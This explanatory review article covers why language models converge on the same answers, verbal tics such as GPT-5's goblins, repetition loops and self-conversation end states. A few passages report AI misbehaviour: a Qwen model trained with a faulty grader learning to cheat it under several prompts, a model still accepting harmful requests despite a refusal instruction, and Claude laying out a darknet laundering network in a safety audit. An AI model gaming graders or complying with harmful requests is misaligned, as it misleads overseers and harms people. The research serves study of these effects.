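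A better explanation is that the models had learned much the same associations before any company trained them to be assistants. For each category, Parikh took the answers that the 105 models gave most often, about six on average, and checked which one a base model rated most likely. The base models of four open model families rated the most common answer likeliest in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

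Post-training then strengthens these associations. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the overall favourites made up 23% of the base model's answers and 54% after supervised fine-tuning, with little change at later stages. Part of this jump comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, but it also fits the formula at the end of the last section, in which typicality bias favours answers that were already likely under the base model. If several base models favour the same answers, sharpening each model's distribution makes the models more alike.

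Developers also train models on text written by other models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or contamination from synthetic text could explain the overlaps they found, but companies don't publish enough about how they train their models for anyone to test this.

In the open OLMo models, the habit of choosing "serendipity" may come from fine-tuning data. The 32B base model never chose the word in 199 tries, while the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those show a model using an imaginary random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh found only a correlation, and later training stages reduced the habit to 2%.

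Convergence also depends on choices made after the base model is trained. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base, but V3-0324 gave the same word eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7.

### Why quality scores miss the problem

Developers usually score answers one at a time, so a good joke scores just as well when the model repeats it. Olmo 3's stories got better during training but less varied. As the last section described, the finished Think model's stories nearly always beat the base model's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that, over the same training, the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

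Jiang and colleagues found that scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges agreed less with people's average ratings among answers that people rated about equally good. They had collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs.

Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a correlation tends to shrink when the scores being compared hardly vary. The drop still matters for training, because if people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one higher, reinforcement learning will favour that one.

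### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest way to recover variety is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user might ask the model to write five jokes about coffee and give the probability of each. The user or a program can then pick one at random.

The idea is that different prompts collapse to different answers. If the prompt requests one joke, the most likely reply is the joke the model tells most often. If it requests a distribution of jokes, the most likely reply is a list that resembles the range of jokes in the training text. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to name a US state, it kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas. When it listed states with probabilities, its average probabilities over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training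 text.

For creative writing, they compared this method with asking for one answer and with asking for five answers without probabilities. The table gives diversity scores in percent, averaged over the models tested.

| Task | One answer | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

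Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for five answers without probabilities produced 59% to 89% of that gain, so most of it didn't depend on the probabilities. The probabilities made more difference when people judged the stories. Readers rated pairs of stories from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the averages were 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

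Zhang and colleagues also report that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of a base model's diversity. This figure comes from poems by one model family, Tülu 3 70B. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. After preference training, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Full recovery may not be desirable, since some of a base model's variety probably comes from text that wanders off the task.

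The method works less well in smaller models. Gains in diversity were 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for smaller models from the same families, and the basic version of the method lowered quality more in the smaller models. Quality also falls if the list is too long.

A later test on two smaller open models was more favourable. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried verbalized sampling on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of story prompts. Diversity rose by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9, and quality rose by 1 to 7 points out of 100 in all four comparisons.

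Simply asking for originality is less reliable. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian made up 44% of the answers and the top three fruits made up 84%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings spread out considerably, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that a labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 34%.

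### Changing the rewards or the training data

Developers can also change what training rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose analysis of the KL penalty appeared in the last section, propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that pass, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Every passing answer y then receives a new reward:

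R′(y) = R(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward. Putting R′ into the formula for the optimal model gives, for every passing answer,

π_ref(y) · exp(R′(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so the optimal model gives all good answers equally often. In the earlier case of two correct methods, the reference model uses one 99 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1 and a reward of 1 for each, MARA raises the rare method's reward to about 1.46, just enough to make the two equally common.

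The rule depends on a reliable threshold. If a flawed reward model scores nonsense above the threshold, the nonsense gets an especially large bonus, because the reference model would almost never write it. Training also can't reward a rare method until the model happens to use it.

Another approach is to reward a model for giving answers that differ from one another. *Forty Shades of Blue*, a September 2026 paper, trains Qwen3-8B to answer each prompt in six numbered roles, with instructions as simple as "You are role 3". An answer receives a diversity reward based on its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if it passes a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Extra penalties discourage superficial differences, such as switching language or writing at great length.

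When *Forty Shades of Blue* requested a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original gave 18. This count is stronger evidence than a higher score on an embedding measure would be, because the training rewarded embedding distance. The trained model's average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10.3 percentage points. If the user leaves out the role number, the model answers normally.

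Xu and colleagues start from the fine-tuning data instead. They collect many answers to each prompt from several models and choose a small set that covers as many different kinds of answer as possible. During training they add random noise to the model's internal representation of a few special tokens in the prompt. They hope the model learns to use the noise to select an answer, so that new noise produces a different one.

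On one set of story prompts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's diversity score from 30.2 to 41.4 and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0. Without the noise, the varied examples raised diversity to 40.1 but quality to only 41.8. So nearly all the extra variety came from the data, as one would expect if fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples. The noise mainly improved quality, which is harder to explain. Verbalized sampling on the model before this training scored 42.1 for diversity and 42.3 for quality, so the training's main advantage over prompting was better stories.

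For questions about values, Dierking and colleagues suggest letting the developer choose the mix of positions. Their method, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to classify the position each sampled answer takes, and training penalises the gap between the resulting mix and the developer's target. They prove that the ideal version of the penalty changes how often each position appears but not the relative frequency of answers within a position. So far they have tested the method in two small experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the mix moved closer to the target.

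### Can prompting repair the loss?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that aligned models keep much of their diversity and that prompting alone can bring it out. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that the loss is in the weights and "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". The two studies tested different things, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

The Olmo study tested one change at inference, inserting an empty reasoning block so that the Think models skipped their step-by-step reasoning. It then sampled final answers one at a time. Variety barely changed. The largest reported gain was on stories, where diversity rose by 0.046, a small part of what training had removed. But the study never tried asking for several answers in one request, so its conclusion about inference in general is too broad.

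Even the narrower result may not apply everywhere. When Parikh turned off reasoning in 25 models that allow it, 22 of them gave less conventional one-word answers.

Jiang and colleagues, who wrote *Artificial Hivemind*, are sometimes cited on the same side. They tried a different sampling method, but most of the similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as concluding that solutions are needed "at the model training level", and reply that the failure of one sampler can't rule out better prompts. Another version of the paper makes the milder claim that changes at inference and in training are both part of the solution.

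On current evidence, the tendency to give the same answer is in the weights, but many models' weights also contain alternative answers, and a different prompt can elicit some of them. With such a prompt, Tülu's poems were about two-thirds as diverse as the base model's.

Training can also leave a model unable to give alternative answers even when prompted for them. In the experiments on cultural values described in the last section, Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse from loss of steerability. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In loss of steerability, the model can no longer take another perspective when told to. A model can have the first problem without the second, but Llama 3.1 ended up with both. In multiple-choice tests, the rate at which it could choose the side it hadn't been trained on when asked fell almost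 to zero. A little further training brought that rate back above 90% without changing the model's default much.

Some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list. Ordinary post-training mixes many goals and is rarely this one-sided, so the result is better read as a warning about what heavy training can do than as a description of current chatbots.

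### When sameness is harmless

When a question has one correct answer, such as Albert Einstein's date of birth, agreement between samples or between companies' models is a sign that training has worked. People also give similar answers to some prompts, such as completing "as busy as a", and a model that gives the same answers isn't failing.

The case is less clear when there are several ways to reach a correct answer, because repeating a wrong solution doesn't help. On HumanEval, Olmo's Think model solved 87.7% of programming problems on the first try, and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With sixteen tries per problem, the Instruct model solved 98.2% and the Think model 95.7%.

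A narrow default can also be useful where tastes differ, if users can easily override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products and switches when it learns that the user is vegan. Sameness does more harm in stories, brainstorming and contested questions, where users may never learn what the other answers would have been.

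## How a verbal habit spreads from one training run to the next

A model can vary its answers and still repeat the same expression across them. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that has little to do with what the reply needs. The best-documented example is the GPT-5 series' habit of mentioning goblins, because OpenAI investigated the cause and published its findings.

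### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the chatbot's replies for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, and the company wasn't especially alarmed.

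The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later. This time OpenAI found that they clustered in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Choosing it added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of replies contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of the two rates is

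(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

Reply for reply, Nerdy produced about 78 times as many goblins as the rest of ChatGPT.

That figure doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt, since a model told to be playful will probably use odder metaphors anyway. So OpenAI examined its reinforcement learning data. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with either word. As with the GPT-4o update a year earlier, OpenAI had misjudged what a reward signal would encourage.

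If the creature words had made no difference to the scores, the share would have been around half. But 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much extra reward answers with goblins received. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness.

### Why the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt.

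The same weights produce both the Nerdy replies and the others, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under another. A simplified calculation shows why the two rates might rise in proportion. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose training adds the same amount, δ, to the score of "goblin" under every prompt. This multiplies the word's odds by e^δ, which is about 3 when δ is 1.1. If the word used to appear in one of every 100 Nerdy replies and one of every 7,800 other replies, it would now appear in about three of every 100 and three of every 7,800.

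Other replies outnumbered Nerdy ones by 39 to 1, so in this example they would contain a third of all the goblins even though the second change looks negligible.

Transfer from the Nerdy training would produce a proportional rise, but so could another reward in the same training run, if that reward happened to favour creatures under every prompt. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this, and outsiders can't repeat the investigation without OpenAI's models and training data.

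The closest outside test used much smaller models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to mention goblins through supervised fine-tuning on example answers rather than with a reward. They repeated the training with 15 system prompts and checked how often each resulting model mentioned goblins under prompts it hadn't been trained with.

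When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned them in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under others, and Llama did so in 60% and about 50%. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

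Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the character a model takes on when it has no system prompt. They propose that this persona also influences the model's behavior under every other prompt, so training under a prompt that keeps the model close to its default changes its behavior under all prompts, while training under a more unusual prompt has a more local effect. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before training. The further a prompt moved it, the less widely the new behavior tended to spread. The correlation, averaged across four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

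On that theory, a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed there. A second experiment suggests why it might not have. The researchers first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught it again under one of three other prompts. Without the first stage, the model mentioned goblins in 64% of answers under the prompt used in training and 0.4% under other prompts. With both stages, the rates were 73% and 68%. The first stage alone produced a rate of 46% under the other prompts, so the second stage added about 22 points under prompts that it didn't use.

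GPT-5.4 may have been in a similar position, since OpenAI's models had been using more creature words since at least GPT-5.1. Further rewards under the Nerdy prompt could have strengthened a habit the model already had by default.

Reinforcement learning can also spread a behavior the model didn't have before training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, under a system prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The model learned to cheat the grader on 50% of problems under that prompt. It also cheated on 42% of problems with no system prompt, and on 54% when the prompt told it not to cheat. Cheating is rewarded far more reliably than mentioning a goblin, so the comparison is loose, but in both cases the developer rewarded a behavior under one prompt and the model also showed it under others.

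### How generated training data strengthens a habit

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model uses the word even more readily.

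In the fourth step, a habit can pass to a new model. A reward affects only the model being trained, but a file of example answers can outlast both the reward and the model that wrote them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

Copying alone doesn't make a habit more common. Supervised fine-tuning roughly reproduces the proportions in its data, so if 1% of the examples mention goblins, about 1% of the new model's answers will too. The rate rises only if answers with goblins are more likely than others to get into the data.

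Call this advantage s, the factor by which a goblin improves an answer's odds of selection. If developers repeat the process n times, using only the model's own answers, then

odds after n rounds = starting odds × sⁿ.

With a starting rate of 1%, the rate after five rounds is about 7% if s is 1.5 and about 24% if s is 2. If s is 1, the rate stays at 1% after any number of rounds. Real training sets also contain text from people and other models, which dilutes the effect, but a preference too slight to notice in one round can still matter after several.

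OpenAI's reward audit supports the first two steps, and the rising counts during training support the third. The goblins in GPT-5.5's data fit the fourth, although OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or which model wrote them. It reports no direct test of the last step, such as fine-tuning one copy of a model with the goblin examples and another without them.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

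OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. In its search, it had also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. The increase is hard to explain by the personality prompt and fits the idea that the habit had become part of the model's ordinary behavior.

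When employees noticed goblins in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The public learned of the problem from this instruction, which, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, appeared twice in the prompt. Such an instruction doesn't change the model's weights and may not fully suppress a trained behavior. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to accept every harmful request still accepted 26% of them when a system prompt told it to refuse.

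There is evidence from outside OpenAI that the goblin habit was real. A forum post, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, as seeing the trend across GPT models in its own traffic, where they had no instruction against mentioning creatures. The post's own tests found very little. Asked ten times for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times, while GPT-5.5 never chose it and said "garden" nine times. The post took such results as evidence against blaming RLHF. OpenAI had by then traced the habit to a reward, but published its account only shortly afterwards.

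The tests were poorly suited to detecting the habit. OpenAI had found goblins in metaphors, which don't fit in a one-word answer. Small samples also tend to miss rare words. If one reply in 100 mentions a goblin, ten replies will contain none about 90% of the time.

A more general remedy is to penalise changes in the model's behavior outside the condition that training is meant to affect. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model when there is no system prompt. When the goblin training used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% for Qwen and from about 50% to 6% for Llama. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing the original model's own answers into the training data worked about as well. If OpenAI had done something similar, the goblin mentions might have been limited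 to users who chose Nerdy, though nobody has reported trying this on a model as large as OpenAI's.

It isn't clear whether the habit survives in OpenAI's later models. OpenAI says its changes made mentions of goblins less likely but gives no count for any model after GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models from any developer. The complaints they collected about GPT-6 Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations, which is mild evidence that the model no longer has the goblin habit.

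### Other tics and their causes

Most verbal tics have no such history. The best-known are words such as "delve" and "intricate", which became much more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. According to Wu and colleagues, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 overused words by combining trends in scientific abstracts with a comparison of abstracts written by humans and by GPT-3.5. Their comparisons between models suggested that preference training was a likely contributor, but a small study of people's preferences was inconclusive. The cause of the "serendipity" habit in the OLMo models is also uncertain, even though their developers publish the training data.

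Users also often complain about repeated praise, such as "You're absolutely right." Counting the phrase can show that a model has a verbal tic, but Wu and colleagues point out that it can't show sycophancy, which depends on whether the user was right. They consider preference training a plausible cause of habitual agreement, but add that users' reports aren't enough to identify which part of a company's training is responsible.

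Researchers can find causes more easily when they can train the same model in different ways. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and scored the results for repeated sequences of words. The original model scored 11.51. One reward method, RaR, raised the score to 13.58, while the paper's own method lowered it to 7.52. Some trained models also inserted stray non-English tokens into their stories, a symptom that was easier to see. The differences in the repetition score are modest, but they come from training changes that the researchers chose.

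Even with the same training method, chance can decide which habit a model develops. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) describes 60 training runs in which Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and the rating served as the reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two wordings for the rating request. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward is an extreme case. But the results suggest that an audit of one training run may not predict which tic the next run will produce.

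## How a conversation falls into repetition

The goblin habit was in the models' weights, so it appeared across separate conversations. A repetition loop can develop within a single text, because whatever the model has already written becomes part of its input.

### Why a repeated sentence repeats again

Early language models repeated themselves most often when a program picked the most likely next token at every step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that this method causes both repetition and bland wording. Sampling from all possible tokens produced nonsense instead, such as the invented word "umidauda". The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

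Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it again. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and gave it 3,000 sentences, each repeated 100 times in a row. A third of the sentences came from Wikipedia, a third came from books, and the rest were strings of random words. The researchers tracked how the probability of each token changed as the number of repetitions grew. For example, "oranges" is one possible word after "I love", but it is much more likely after "I love oranges. I love".

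A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, even when the sentence was a random string. Further copies raised the probability almost steadily until it levelled off. It rose faster and ended higher for sentences that had a higher initial probability. Always picking the most likely token tends to produce such sentences, so the model's own output is especially prone to start a loop.

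Small increases in the probability of copying each token compound over a sentence or a whole reply. If the model copies each token of a 20-token sentence with a probability of 90%, it repeats the full sentence 12% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it repeats the sentence 98% of the time and produces about 50 more copies on average before the loop breaks.

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. The rate is about 0.02% in the Wikipedia collection, so the model had almost no loops to learn from. Xu and colleagues suggest that it instead learns a shortcut of copying what followed the same opening earlier.

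Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, put more weight on the training data. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and loops in the output, and greatly reduced the loops by blocking some of the model's attention to repeated words during training. The two accounts are compatible, since ordinary writing constantly repeats names and phrases but rarely whole sentences.

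### The copying mechanism inside a model

Chat models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that copies what followed the current token the last time it appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with the sequence A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer marks C as the token that follows B. At the second B, the induction head uses that mark to locate C and makes C more likely to come next. This account comes from a small two-layer model, and the mechanism in large models is more complicated.

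*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how useful copying turns into a loop when induction heads come to dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads. The survey also describes "repetition neurons", which Hiraoka and Inui identified in 2025. Those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and those near the output push the model to reproduce it. Later work found that these neurons often amplify the signal from induction heads.

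*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared loops that followed ordinary text with loops that the researchers induced with repeated examples in the prompt, and found that several mechanisms can produce the same behavior. In one of them, according to the survey, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the model repeats itself although nothing in the prompt encourages repetition.

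Removing copying altogether would make a model less useful, because induction heads also let it pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) therefore switches off repetition neurons and induction heads, separately and together, to measure how much of that ability the model loses with each reduction in looping.

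### What repetition penalties cost

Developers more often treat the symptom. A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. One common form subtracts a fixed amount, c, for each earlier use, which gives

new odds = old odds × e^(−c × earlier uses).

Suppose a story has a heroine named Mara, and the model gives her name a 90% chance of coming next, or odds of 9 to 1. If c is 0.5 and the name has already appeared six times, the odds fall to about 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31% (assuming the alternatives are new words). The model may then call her by a different name. The same problem occurs in computer code, which has to repeat variable names and brackets.

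A stricter method, n-gram blocking, stops the program from producing any sequence of n words twice. This blocks a repeated book title or proverb as well as a loop. Xu and colleagues object that such methods penalize every repetition, whether or not the text needs it.

Their alternative, DITTO, trains the model on artificial texts that consist of one sentence repeated many times. The loss for each token is

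−log(1 − |p_n − λ p_(n−1)|),

where p_n is the token's probability in the nth copy. The loss is lowest when p_n equals λ times p_(n−1). With λ at 0.5, for example, the model learns to halve a token's probability with each new copy. Xu and colleagues mixed this with ordinary training, so that the model could still learn which repetitions are useful. Loops became much rarer, and the model predicted normal text as well as before.

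DITTO, a training method that penalizes exact repetition, was tested on Wikipedia-style text and news summaries, where the problem is a sentence repeated word for word. Chat models can also keep returning to a theme in new wording, and a penalty on exact words does little to prevent that.

### Two copies of the same model

In February 2026, a researcher connected two copies of the same model and let them talk for 30 turns. Both copies had the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, and each conversation started from one of five open prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Models from the leading companies each settled into a recognisable pattern that was roughly the same for all five prompts.

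When two copies of GPT-5.2 talked to each other, they designed systems and procedures. In one conversation, they drafted version after version of a "Growth Contract" for professional development, and each asked the other for career details to tailor the plan, although neither had a career. Eventually one of them entered "engineering" and proposed a set of projects.

Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into word salad, including the line "YOTTOMNI GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS HYPERBIGBANG, GOD-BRO!" Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others. Its copies discussed honesty and self-awareness, agreed that they had reached a natural end, and exchanged several blank messages. Then one copy remarked that trading silence was the same loop in its final form, and the two said goodbye again.

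One reader pointed out that the open prompts have a slightly mystical tone, which could have influenced the results. But copies of GPT-5.2 did much the same when the researcher told them to talk about climbing. They moved from climbing styles to the difficulty grades that gyms assign, then to writing a tactful remark about grades to use with strangers. They ended by repeating "Grades are local" to each other.

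The researcher then tried to forbid the pattern, which removed the formatting, but the conversation still turned to building procedures. A new system prompt for GPT-5.2 contained nine bans, which covered frameworks, version numbers, code, decision trees and heavy formatting, and told the model to talk as a person would. The conversation began with an ordinary exchange about why busy days can feel alike. By turn 22, the conversation had produced a menu, written in plain sentences, for getting a ten-minute task by picking one word from each of two lists. The last message was a set of rules for writing a rough first sentence.

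With the same bans and an instruction to discuss climbing, three conversations did stay on topic. They became very technical, with long chains of cause and effect about which foot slipped first. A climber who read them said the speakers sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it.

Having one copy play a human user didn't prevent the drift either. Grok's conversation went from spreadsheet tips to a frantic mixture of fantasy football, video-game bosses and synthesizer music. Claude's turned into a long goodbye, in which the copy playing the user narrated closing a laptop.

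When the researcher paired Grok with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet then pointed out that they were only iterating on their own outputs, but they still ended up repeating "Synchroil rests" to each other.

The evidence for each pattern is a handful of conversations, interpreted by one person. A model can also have more than one end state. One reader ran about 30 self-conversations with GPT-4o, and most ended in repeated bullet points about technology. Another reader gave an example of GPT-4o exchanging mystical verse with a character it had developed in an earlier chat. That reader had found such characters very hard to produce in a test, but once a character was present, the mystical pattern followed reliably.

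### Olmo's loops during training

The researcher repeated the experiment on saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, taken at different points in post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the Instruct model exchanged empty offers of help and fell into an exact loop between turns 2 and 11. An early copy of the Think model repeated safety guidelines followed by a growing string of postscripts. A later copy, from step 6,000 of fine-tuning, fell into word-for-word loops in all five conversations.

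DPO eliminated many of these loops. The Instruct model now wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward. Early in reinforcement learning, conversations covered physics, gene editing and the glowing organs of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four out of five consisted of short meditative lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am." The finished models had no single typical pattern, though in some conversations they kept saying goodbye without stopping, in different words each turn.

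This differs from the earlier measurements of Olmo 3, where DPO reduced the variety of the Instruct model's answers across separate conversations. The models differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a training stage can make a model's answers more alike across conversations while making it less likely to fall into repetition within one.

Another reader compressed the transcripts with Brotli, a program that shrinks repetitive files more than varied ones. The ratio of original to compressed size was 57 for Trinity Large, an open-weight model, and 34 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast mostly scored between 11 and 15. The Olmo Think model's ratio was 16 after DPO, and all its fine-tuning copies scored higher, up to 54.

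These figures broadly match the researcher's impressions, but they are noisy. Four files from the same step of Olmo's fine-tuning have ratios of 17, 24, 43 and 54. Conversations between two different models had ratios of only 3 to 4, which suggests that pairing different models helps avoid loops. Part of that gap could come from how the researcher saved the data, because a file that holds several similar conversations compresses better than a file that holds one.

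### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known end state appeared in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4, which it described in the model's system card, or safety report, in May 2025. In 90% to 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of the model, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence, then to profuse thanks, and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty space. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained the spiral emoji 2,725 times.

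Later accounts sometimes exaggerate how often conversations reach spiritual bliss. A forum post, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, puts the share at about 100%. The system card gives a figure of 90% to 100% for philosophical talk about consciousness, but only "most" for the spiritual phase.

The pattern also appeared in automated safety tests in which Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, an auditor tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking, and Claude began by laying out a darknet network with cryptocurrency laundering but ended with verses about a gateless gate. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to do this.

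Newer Claude models settle into different patterns. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The table gives a typical ending for four of these models.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
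| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

By Anthropic's count, spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Later generations' conversations ended up in different places, but many still ended in a loop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on self-conversations.

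*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, an outside study by Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), did find bliss in the Claude 4.5 generation. The researchers ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. The pattern appeared in Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but mostly not in Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano or Claude Haiku 4.5.

The disagreement over Sonnet 4.5 probably comes from different definitions. Anthropic counted long runs of infinity symbols, celebratory emoji and affirmations in capitals. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a judge model sort each conversation into six phases and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". A conversation that dwindled to a few symbols could meet the second definition but not the first. The conversations' greater length is a less likely reason, because the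 four models reached these phases in the first half.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that placing a finished conversation before a set of harmful requests led several models to give safe responses more often, especially when the conversation had reached bliss. The spiritual content may explain little of this effect, because the bliss conversations came mostly from different models than the other conversations, and a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer.

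### How different models pull on each other

Copies of one model share the same leanings, so a conversation between them can't show which one is steering it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, both with copies of themselves and with one another. One side supported a statement and the other opposed it. The researchers converted every message into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected how the models talked more than what they talked about.

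When models debated copies of themselves, the debates ended in a different region for each model. In squared distance, the gap between a model's endings and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread among the model's own endings. The regions remained distinct when the researchers gave both copies a neutral role or repeated some of the debates.

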